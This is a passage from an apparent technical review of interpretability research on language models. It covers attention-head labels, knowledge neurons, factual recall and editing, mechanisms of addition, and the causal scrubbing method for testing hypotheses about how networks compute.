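McDougall and colleagues offered three theories of why such heads form. The heads might restrain overconfidence, cancel naive copying by earlier components, or correct a side effect of using the same vectors for input and output. The side effect can't fully explain the heads, because weaker copy suppression also appears in Pythia, a family of models with separate vectors. The overconfidence theory has some support, since removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, but this change could be a by-product. To test the copying theory, they suggested checking when the heads appear during training.

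In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested three Pythia models on the indirect object task at checkpoints saved during training. All three models preferred the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, for part of training. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model favoured the right name on only 31.7% of prompts, although its general language modelling improved throughout this period. By that step, a set of heads was already copying the repeated name to the output. Replacing these heads' outputs with their average over prompts without a repeated name raised the right name's logit relative to the repeated name's in every model.

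Head 8.9, which suppresses the repeated name in the finished 160M model, is barely active at this stage. It gives the second mention of the name an attention weight of 0.009, which rises to 0.85 a thousand steps later and 0.93 by the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin copied only this head's final weights into the early checkpoint. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, which is 35% of the total improvement between that checkpoint and the end of training. The same procedure recovered 68% of the improvement in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

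This order fits the theory that suppression develops to correct copying, but Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to know why copying comes first. Their suppressing head also differs from the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. It helps the model by suppressing the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress the right one. Because Dahiya and Blondin selected the head for its effect on this task, "suppressing head" is a narrow label, as "negative name mover" once was. The label also fits only later in training, since head 8.9 does almost no suppression at step 2,000.

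### Split: induction heads and function-vector heads

"Induction head" originally referred to one behaviour, continuing a sequence that has appeared before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) added the much larger claim that these heads drive in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt to improve later predictions. The most detailed evidence came from small models with one to three layers and no MLP layers. In the two-layer models, the only rival explanation the paper considered was a simpler kind of copying head.

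In 2023, researchers identified other heads that might explain in-context learning. When a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms, these heads write a vector that represents the task. Adding this "function vector" to the model's activations can make it perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

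They gave every head two scores. The induction score measures how strongly a head shows the induction attention pattern on repeated random tokens. The function-vector score is causal. Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples, shuffled the answers so that the examples taught nothing, and replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task. The score is the resulting gain for the right answer:

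S_FV = f(shuffled prompt, head set to task average)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y]

where f(…)[y] is the model's output for the right answer y. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads on one score had no member in common with the top 2% on the other, and in the remaining five models the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse was also true.

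That correlation made the results of earlier ablation studies misleading. Yin and Steinhardt reproduced the finding that removing the top induction heads reduces accuracy on tasks taught by example. But when they removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, the damage in models with more than a billion parameters was about the same as from removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

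The 2022 study also measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrows with size. The older result holds for predicting long texts, but not for learning a task from examples. Small model size also hid the difference, because in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds of head matter about equally for tasks taught by example.

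The comparison gives function-vector heads some advantage, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on tasks taught by example and then tested them on tasks of the same kind, while they selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) selected function-vector heads without measuring their effect on the answer. They predicted each head's output from its average attention between pairs of token types and ranked heads by how far their actual output differed from the prediction. Function vectors from the highest-ranked heads worked about as well as those from heads chosen by causal tests. This makes it less likely that the category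 is a product of the causal score, though it doesn't repeat the ablation comparison.

A head's category can also change during training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps a model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. They think it less likely that the heads that changed do both jobs and their attention merely becomes more varied, because function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal on their own.

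### Split: copying tokens and copying concepts

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) divided induction heads by the unit they copy. Models often break a word into several tokens, such as "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time would be poorly suited to translating a word, because the word may have a different number of tokens in the other language. Feucht and colleagues proposed that other heads copy the whole word or its meaning.

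Researchers tested whether the attention heads that copy single tokens (token heads) differ from those that carry whole words (concept heads). They used a prompt that contained random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, then repeated the random tokens and the word's first token. They patched each head's output from the position just before the repeated word into a run in which the first half of the prompt was different. A token head should raise the probability of the next token, which is the word's first. A concept head should also raise the probability of the word's second token, one step before the model has to predict it. When heads were ranked by each effect, the two rankings had little overlap in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token heads attended to the token they were about to copy, and concept heads attended to the end of the word, where earlier studies had found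 that models tend to store its meaning.

The ablations separated the two kinds of head by what they contribute. In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | little effect |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little effect | accuracy drops |

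The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use either route. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences it had previously repeated word for word, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. These results are strong evidence for the split because each group can fail while the other keeps working. However, the separation was weaker for single-token words, and ablating token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9b.

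The standard test for induction heads uses random tokens, which form no multi-token words to copy, so it could not have revealed concept heads or any other head that depends on meaning. Testing with natural words, or considering the competing hypothesis that models copy meanings as well as tokens, would have exposed the problem.

Neither split produces clean groups. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token-copying score but also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a concept. Cho and colleagues object to the growing list of names for heads because it obscures how heads are related and how one kind develops into another. They would describe each head by the main directions in its QK and OV matrices, which places all heads in one continuous space. The graded scores in both studies support this view,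 but the discrete groups still predicted which tasks an ablation would damage.

### Contested: knowledge neurons

Most labels for attention heads describe a behaviour, but calling a neuron a "knowledge neuron" makes the stronger claim that it stores a fact. Dai and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for neurons in the MLP layers of BERT, an early language model from Google. According to *Memory³* (2024), Dai's team found that a fact often depended on one or a few neurons, and that they could update single facts by manipulating those neurons.

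The claim built on an earlier description of MLP layers as a kind of memory. If K and V are the layer's two weight matrices and σ is its nonlinear function, the layer computes:

MLP(x) = σ(x Kᵀ) V

Each neuron has a row of K, its "key", and a row of V, its "value". When the input x matches the key, the neuron activates and adds its value to the residual stream. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues point out that the keys in the original work responded to shallow patterns, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a". They call it an ambitious further step to claim that the same neurons store factual knowledge such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa).

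Dai and colleagues found their neurons with integrated gradients, an attribution method that gradually raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and adds up how strongly the probability of the answer responds at each step. A neuron with a high score influences the answer "Ottawa". It might store the fact, promote place names in general, or help determine whether the model gives a name at all. If it stores the fact, removing it should make the answer less likely, and unrelated facts should depend on different neurons.

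*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports both tests for one layer and 20 prompts, with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 by attribution on at least 16 prompts, so the method kept finding the same neurons for unrelated facts. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper calls them "routing neurons" because they had been pushing the model towards function words.

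The second result contradicts the usual definition of a knowledge neuron. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes knowledge neurons as those whose suppression stops a model from expressing a particular fact. In the 2026 replication, suppressing the neurons that the attribution method selected had the opposite effect. Unlike "negative name mover", the label failed on the kind of prompt for which researchers had introduced it, so it can't be defended as correct but incomplete. Still, 20 prompts and one layer are a narrow basis for rejecting every knowledge neuron, and they don't invalidate the successful edits in BERT. Those edits show that the neurons can control an answer, but a neuron could do that without storing the answer.

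A simple control, which runs the attribution method on unrelated facts and counts how many neurons they share, could have exposed the weakness earlier. The method is still in use; *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to find neurons associated with knowledge of social bias, then strengthens them to make a model less biased. This kind of intervention can work whether or not the neurons store anything, as long as they influence the output in the desired way.

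### Contested: duplicate token and induction heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues had weak evidence for three labels in their circuit: "duplicate token" for head 0.10 and "induction" for heads 5.8 and 5.9. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, dropped all three. Their main subject is a measure of how strongly two heads are connected, calculated from the weights alone. Each head of GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional part of the residual stream and reads from others of the same size. If θ₁ to θ₆₄ are the angles between the part that one head writes to and the part that a later head reads from, the measure is:

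PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The score ranges from 0, when the two parts share no directions, to 64, when they are identical. It is high between the output of S-inhibition head 8.10 and the queries of name mover 9.6, which agrees with the path patching results.

However, Yamagiwa and colleagues reassigned the labels based on attention patterns over repeated random tokens rather than on this measure, which they state does not directly identify what a head does. Wang and colleagues had used a similar method. The scores below measure attention to an earlier copy of the current token for heads 0.5 and 0.10, and attention to the token after that copy for the other heads.

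| Head | Label in 2022 | Label in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | duplicate token | 0.703 |
| 0.10 | duplicate token | label dropped | below 0.023 |
| 5.1 | none | induction | 0.936 |
| 5.5 | induction | induction | 0.927 |
| 5.8, 5.9 | induction | label dropped | below 0.367 |
| 9.9 | name mover | name mover | 0.458 |
| 5.0 | none | induction | 0.425 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | negative name mover | 0.367 |

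Some of these assignments follow from a rule that each head gets only one label. Head 9.9 has a higher induction score than head 5.0, but only 5.0 gets the induction label, because 9.9 already had another. Head 10.7 also ranks in the top ten for induction, though it lowers the logit of the token it attends to, whereas an induction head raises it. Copy suppression explains the ranking, because on a repeated sequence the induction heads have just predicted the token that followed the earlier copy, so 10.7 attends to that token as well.

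The new labels describe behaviour on random tokens more consistently than the old ones. They don't show that Wang and colleagues were wrong to include heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 in the circuit, since path patching had found that these heads affect the S-inhibition heads on the task's own prompts. Path patching had not picked out head 5.1, although that head has a near-perfect induction pattern. The plots that Wang and colleagues published already showed a high duplicate-token score for 0.5 and a low one for 0.10, so the missing evidence was not a wider range of inputs. To learn what 5.8 and 5.9 contribute to the task, researchers would have to find out what the two heads write and how the S-inhibition heads use it, which attention scores on random tokens can't show.

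## Factual recall and arithmetic: known locations, disputed computations

Researchers broadly agree on which layers and token positions language models use to recall facts and add numbers, but they disagree about what those layers compute. Both behaviours depend heavily on MLP layers, where thousands of neurons each contribute a little, so a short list of attention heads, like the one used to explain the indirect object circuit, cannot explain either behaviour.

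### Causal tracing and the storage claim

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked which internal states let GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. The corrupted run adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"). The patched run keeps the noise but restores one activation from the clean run. The activation's effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of the right answer.

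Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At this position, MLP layers contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to give its answer there.

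Meng and colleagues then restored early states while fixing the MLP outputs at the same token to their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but it still did when they fixed the attention outputs instead. The early states therefore matter largely because the middle MLP layers process them. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that these layers store facts. They proposed that each layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds stored properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

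Causal tracing alone can't establish storage, since a layer might pass on or reformat a fact that another layer supplied. Meng and colleagues tested the hypothesis by editing weights. They treated an MLP layer's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. Unlike the knowledge neuron thesis, this view spreads a fact over the whole matrix. For a key k that represents the subject and a value v that makes the model give a new answer, they changed the matrix to:

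W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C records how keys vary in ordinary text, which helps limit damage to other memories. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. With this method, called ROME, the edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of facts in a standard test. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so this score is weak evidence about storage. Better evidence comes from a harder set of false statements, on which ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without spreading to other subjects. The other methods that Meng and colleagues tried were worse either at carrying over to rephrased prompts or at leaving other subjects unchanged.

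As with knowledge neurons, changing an answer by editing a layer doesn't prove that the layer stores the fact, because the edit could leave the original fact in place and add a stronger signal that masks it. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing layers other than those identified by localisation methods can also change a fact. ROME's success therefore doesn't show that facts are stored specifically in the middle MLP layers.

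### Recall in stages

The finding by Hase and colleagues led Geva, Bastings and colleagues to ask, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), how information about a fact moves through the network. They studied GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple". They describe three stages.

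In the first stage, early MLP layers add many properties associated with the subject to the representation at its last token. Geva and colleagues projected this representation onto the vocabulary and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half the tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

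In the second stage, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token. In the third, information from the enriched subject reaches it too. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking attention from the last token to chosen positions over a window of layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

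The third stage also selects the answer from the subject's many properties. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the last position promoted the final answer more strongly than any other token. An MLP layer did so for only 31.3%. When an attention layer did this, the answer's average rank in the subject's representation was about 1,000, so attention had not simply copied the top candidate.

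This stage complicates the claim that MLP layers store facts, because part of the association may be in attention weights. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, among that head's top ten outputs. These percentages are approximate because the analysis applied the weights to the subject's initial token vectors, whereas a head in the running model receives the enriched representation.

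*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) revised the account of the last stage, describing recall as several independent contributions that add up to the right answer. Some heads extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks for something else, so the relation in the prompt does not fully control what attention retrieves. The agreement about location also depends on the type of model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-style models but finds that factual recall in the Qwen family depends more on attention.

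### Fact Finding: a lookup that resisted decomposition

The staged account treats the early MLP layers as a black box that receives a name and returns properties. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out how these layers do this. They studied a narrow task in which Pythia 2.8B had to classify about 1,500 athletes by sport (baseball, basketball or American football).

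The team first removed everything the task did not need. For an athlete with a two-token name, attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the surname's position. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined tokens into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the sport. These five layers achieved 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names, where guessing would give about 33%. Having located the computation this precisely, the team then tried to explain what the five layers do.

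The difficulty is that the model has to combine the two names. It should link "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" to basketball without doing the same for every Michael or every Duncan. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect combinations of names directly and each add all the facts about the athletes they detect. A neuron for one athlete could compute:

max(0, is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

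This is 1 only when both names are present. The hypothesis allowed each neuron to serve many athletes, with the errors cancelling out across neurons. It made three predictions, and all of them failed:

- **The five layers should work independently.** Cutting the connections between them, by replacing what one layer passes to another with an average, clearly damaged performance. The team considered this weak evidence, because later layers might just expect a fixed adjustment from earlier ones.
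- **The same neurons should supply every fact about an athlete.** The team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated, except for two facts whose answers were both years.
- **The neurons that feed the later attention heads should combine the names themselves.** The team measured how much more a neuron responded to a full name than its responses to the separate names would predict. Typically, only about 23% of this extra response in the signal reaching head 16.20, which reads out the sport, arose in the neurons feeding it directly. Earlier layers had already combined the names.

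The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", has two steps. The first layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, and later layers look up the code. Scrambling would solve a problem with the original tokens. If a neuron's input f is just a sum of contributions from the two names, then:

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Unless the codes are scrambled, a neuron that responds strongly to both real players must also respond strongly to at least one of the two mixed-up names.

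A classifier identified the athlete's sport correctly about 50% of the time from the original tokens, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger rise between layers 4 and 5. If the early layers only scrambled names, the classifier should have been unable to read the sport from them. These layers also produced larger outputs for real athletes than for invented names, which pure scrambling would not do. Other evidence favoured a weaker version of the scrambling hypothesis. The MLP outputs were 60–70% of the way to destroying the additive pattern above, compared with 20–40% for layers with shuffled weights, so training had made the layers better at breaking up that pattern.

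One neuron in layer 5 did have an interpretable role. It distinguished baseball players from other athletes with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", so the label "baseball neuron" is accurate only for this task.

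The team stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work. They had ruled out the strong forms of both hypotheses, and the weaker form of hash and lookup was so flexible that they could not find a good way to falsify it. They also suspected that there was little left to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so the network has to memorise each pair separately. Nothing in training favours arranging such a table in a way that people can read. The team recommended studying the properties that the early layers produce and how later layers use them, without trying to explain the lookup itself.

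This argument explains the failure but does not prove it was inevitable. The team tested two main hypotheses, and their 1,500 facts were few compared with the roughly 10,000 neurons in each of the five layers. However, small networks that they trained purely to memorise arbitrary pairs were no easier to interpret, which supports their suspicion. If they are right, there is no better description of the rule the layers follow than the list of athletes and their sports.

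### Where addition happens

Addition should be more promising, because a network could learn its rule instead of memorising every sum. Work on localising it began in 2023, when Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan identified a circuit for arithmetic in several language models and traced how information flows through it. They did not explain how the circuit combines the two numbers.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found the same overall structure in Llama3-8B. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final token, where the middle and upper MLP layers produce the answer. For addition, a circuit of six heads and all the MLP layers had a faithfulness of 0.97. A linear classifier could read the answer accurately at the final token only from layer 16 onwards. These results show where the model calculates the answer, but not whether it carries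 digits, as people do on paper, or uses another method. Three groups have since proposed accounts of that method, which can be compared on the sum 36 + 59 = 95.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle or late MLP layer were enough to answer arithmetic questions correctly. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found simple patterns in many of the plots. Some neurons responded when the result fell within a certain range, others when a number had a particular last digit or left a particular remainder when divided.

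On this account, the model adds 36 and 59 by combining the effects of many neurons, none of which does the addition alone. Three hypothetical neurons, each of a type that Nikankin and colleagues describe, illustrate this. The first responds to results between 90 and 100 and slightly raises the logits of all those numbers. The second does the same for results ending in 5, and the third for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. All three raise the logit of 95, while only the first raises the logit of 94 and only the second raises the logit of 85. Other neurons respond to just one of the two numbers being added, for example to an even first number, and pass this information to later layers.

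An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers defined the heuristic types after looking at the neurons, gave each type many possible settings, and required only 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and those the heuristic predicted.

The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing all neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the heuristic applied, and usually by less on other sums. Nikankin and colleagues also used the labels to predict which neurons the model would need for a given sum. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 predicted neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero,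 even early in training. The labels can therefore be used to predict when neurons matter, which is not possible with a patching score alone.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. Their explanation of the models' mistakes is weaker. Sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons, on average, than those it got right. The neurons gave the right answer only slightly less total support on the sums it got wrong.

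### The clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the residual stream at a number's token contains a line, which tracks the number's size, and several circles, around which the number moves like the hand of a clock. They model the representation of a number a as:

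h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix C sets the directions of these parts in the residual stream, and T is how far one must count to go once around a circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles on each circle, as follows for 36 + 59:

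| Period T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

The line distinguishes 95 from 195. The circle with period 100 could in principle identify 95 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would cause mistakes. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10.

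Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by running GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, then replacing the residual stream at that number's token with the helical fit for the correct number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, so the helix reproduced about 86% of the effect. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula probably doesn't succeed through flexibility alone.

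In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the final token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a new helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test this in individual neurons, the researchers fitted a sum of straight lines and waves to the input of each of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. With all other neurons ablated, the model performed about 75% as well on the fitted inputs as on the real ones.

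The crucial step remains unexplained. To combine two angles, the network could use a trigonometric identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For the circle with period 10, this gives (−0.809 × 0.809) − (−0.588 × −0.588) = −1, which is the cosine of 180°. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. They have evidence for what enters and leaves layers 14 to 18, but the clock algorithm is a hypothesis about the computation in between. Researchers first proposed the clock for modular addition in small trained networks, some of which turned out to use a different algorithm.

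The helix also explains some models and tasks better than others. The helix for the sum had a weaker causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. For multiplication and integer division in GPT-J, the fitted helix of a number accounted for less of the effect than a general-purpose summary of the activations, though both had the same number of dimensions.

### Two parallel paths

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. One estimates the approximate size of the sum. The other finds its last digit with features that act like entries in an addition table. One such feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, the first path estimates a sum in the nineties and the second gives a last digit of 5, which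 together leave only 95.

These features are units in a substitute for the original model's MLP layers, not the model's own neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025, *Circuit Tracing*) trained the substitute so that its units would be active less often than neurons and easier to interpret. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer on one prompt. A graph can have millions of connections, so they pruned it, typically removing about nine-tenths of the features while losing 20% of the behaviour explained.

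The substitute may calculate the answer differently from the model. In a small test model with 18 layers, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the model on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to each graph that make the outputs match exactly, but these cannot guarantee that the mechanisms match. They therefore change features in the real model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. The effects generally agree, with some deviations. The method also holds attention fixed, so a graph can't explain why the model brings the two numbers together.

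### Whether the accounts conflict

All three accounts divide the problem in a similar way, and none of them involves carrying a 1 from the units to the tens:

| Account | Approximate size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | neurons for results in a range, such as 90–100 | neurons for results ending in 5 |
| Clock | the line and the circle with period 100 | the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 |
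| Attribution graph | the approximate path | the features for 6 + 9 |

The choice of models alone cannot explain why the first two accounts differ, since both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But Nikankin and colleagues described what makes single neurons respond, while Kantamneni and Tegmark described the representation that neurons read. A neuron that reads a helix can look like a heuristic. Suppose its input is the sum of three waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, each of which peaks at 5. This input is 3 for any result ending in 5 and at most 0.5 for any other. Someone plotting the neuron's activations could correctly label it "result ends in 5", and someone fitting waves to them could correctly say that it reads the helix.

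The two groups also concentrated on different stages. In GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues analysed neurons from about layer 17 onwards. Most of these neurons are in layers where, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the model has already built the helix for the sum and is reading the answer from it. The model could therefore build a shared representation of the sum in earlier layers and use a collection of heuristics in later ones. Heuristic neurons could even build that representation, since nobody has shown that the network uses the trigonometric identity.

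Researchers mainly disagree about whether the model computes the sum as one intermediate quantity or combines the outputs of many independent rules to get the answer. The patching results support an intermediate quantity in GPT-J, because a nine-term helix fitted for the sum reproduces much of the effect of the final token's activations at some layers. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues show that the answer depends on many specialised neurons, but ablating a network that reads a shared sum through such neurons would give similar results.

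An experiment could distinguish between the two views by rotating only the period-10 circle in the helix for the sum by 36°. If later layers read a shared sum, the answer's last digit should rise by one for nearly all pairs of numbers. If independent rules respond to the original numbers, the rotation should have this effect for only some pairs, depending on which neurons they activate.

Any answer may apply only to models that treat a number like 36 as a single token. Gemma-2-9B instead gives each digit its own token, so it needs further steps to combine them. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both expect that models that split numbers into digits might add differently.

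## Causal scrubbing

The accounts of addition are hard to compare partly because each group tested its account differently. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons that their labels picked out, while Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with values from a formula. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes a single test for almost any account of how a network works. The researcher writes the account down precisely, and an algorithm makes every swap of activations that should be harmless if the account is true. If performance falls, the account is wrong or incomplete.

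### What a hypothesis consists of

A hypothesis has three parts:

1. G is a graph of the network's computation. Its nodes are calculations, and its edges carry results from one calculation to the next. The researcher can split or merge nodes, as long as G gives the same output as the network on every input in the dataset.
2. I, the interpretation graph, is usually much smaller. Its nodes compute features that people can understand, such as "the first number is above 3".
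3. The mapping c assigns each node of I to a different node of G. If two nodes are connected in I, their counterparts must be connected in G.

Under the hypothesis, nodes of G without a counterpart in I are irrelevant to the behaviour. For the other nodes, the test relies on a fairly weak claim. For example, it requires that any two inputs can exchange activations if the first number is above 3 in both or in neither, but the researcher doesn't need to know what those activations look like.

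Researchers can make more detailed claims by rewriting G. If p is a researcher's prediction of an activation a, then a = p + (a − p), and the two terms can become separate nodes. The researcher can then hypothesise that only p matters, which lets the algorithm replace a − p with its value on a random input.

### The algorithm by hand

Suppose a network receives three numbers from 0 to 9 and should answer "yes" if at least one of the first two is above 3. Nodes A, B and C each take all three numbers as input, and node D computes the answer from their outputs. The hypothesis is that A tests whether the first number is above 3, B tests the second, D checks whether either test succeeded, and C doesn't matter.

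The algorithm starts from a reference input, say (5, 1, 7), for which the right answer is "yes", and works backwards from the output:

1. D should answer "yes" on the reference input. The algorithm picks a random input on which D should also answer "yes", such as (2, 6, 4).
2. On (2, 6, 4), A's test should fail and B's should succeed. For A, the algorithm picks a random input whose first number is not above 3, such as (1, 9, 8). For B, it picks one whose second number is above 3, such as (7, 5, 0). For C, any input will do, such as (0, 3, 2).
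3. A should depend only on the first number. The algorithm keeps the 1 and takes the other two numbers from another random input, so A might receive (1, 0, 9). B keeps its 5 and might receive (6, 5, 3).
4. D runs on the resulting activations of A, B and C, and the algorithm compares its answer with the right answer for (5, 1, 7).

If the hypothesis is correct, the network still answers "yes", although none of the numbers it received came from the reference input. The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss, which measures how wrong the answers are. Causal scrubbing checks only that performance stays the same, while a related approach, causal abstraction, also checks that outputs change as the hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a general theory of that approach.

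The Redwood researchers report the result as a share of performance recovered:

recovery = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the intact network, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps. L_shuffled is the loss when the network's outputs are scored against the labels of randomly chosen inputs.

Suppose the network above is always right, but a researcher wrongly believes that B doesn't matter and that D only indicates whether the first number is above 3. If all digits are equally common, each number is above 3 in 60% of inputs. The scrubbed network is right whenever the first number is above 3. Otherwise its answer depends on B's activation from a random input, which gives the right answer 52% of the time. Overall it is right on 80.8% of inputs, compared with 73.1% for shuffled answers, which are often right because "yes" is the right answer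 for 84% of inputs. With the error rate as the loss, recovery is (26.9 − 19.2) / 26.9, or about 29%.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis explains the computation. For example, the hypothesis "the whole network computes the right answer" allows swaps only between inputs with the same right answer, so it scores 100% without explaining how the network computes that answer. A hypothesis should therefore be judged by both its score and its specificity.

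### The case for resampling

Earlier studies mostly used zero or mean ablation to test whether a component was irrelevant. Chan and colleagues argue that this tests the wrong claim. Researchers who call a component irrelevant usually mean that its activations carry no information the task needs, not that the network would work equally well without it. Resampling removes an activation's connection to the current input but preserves its usual range of values.

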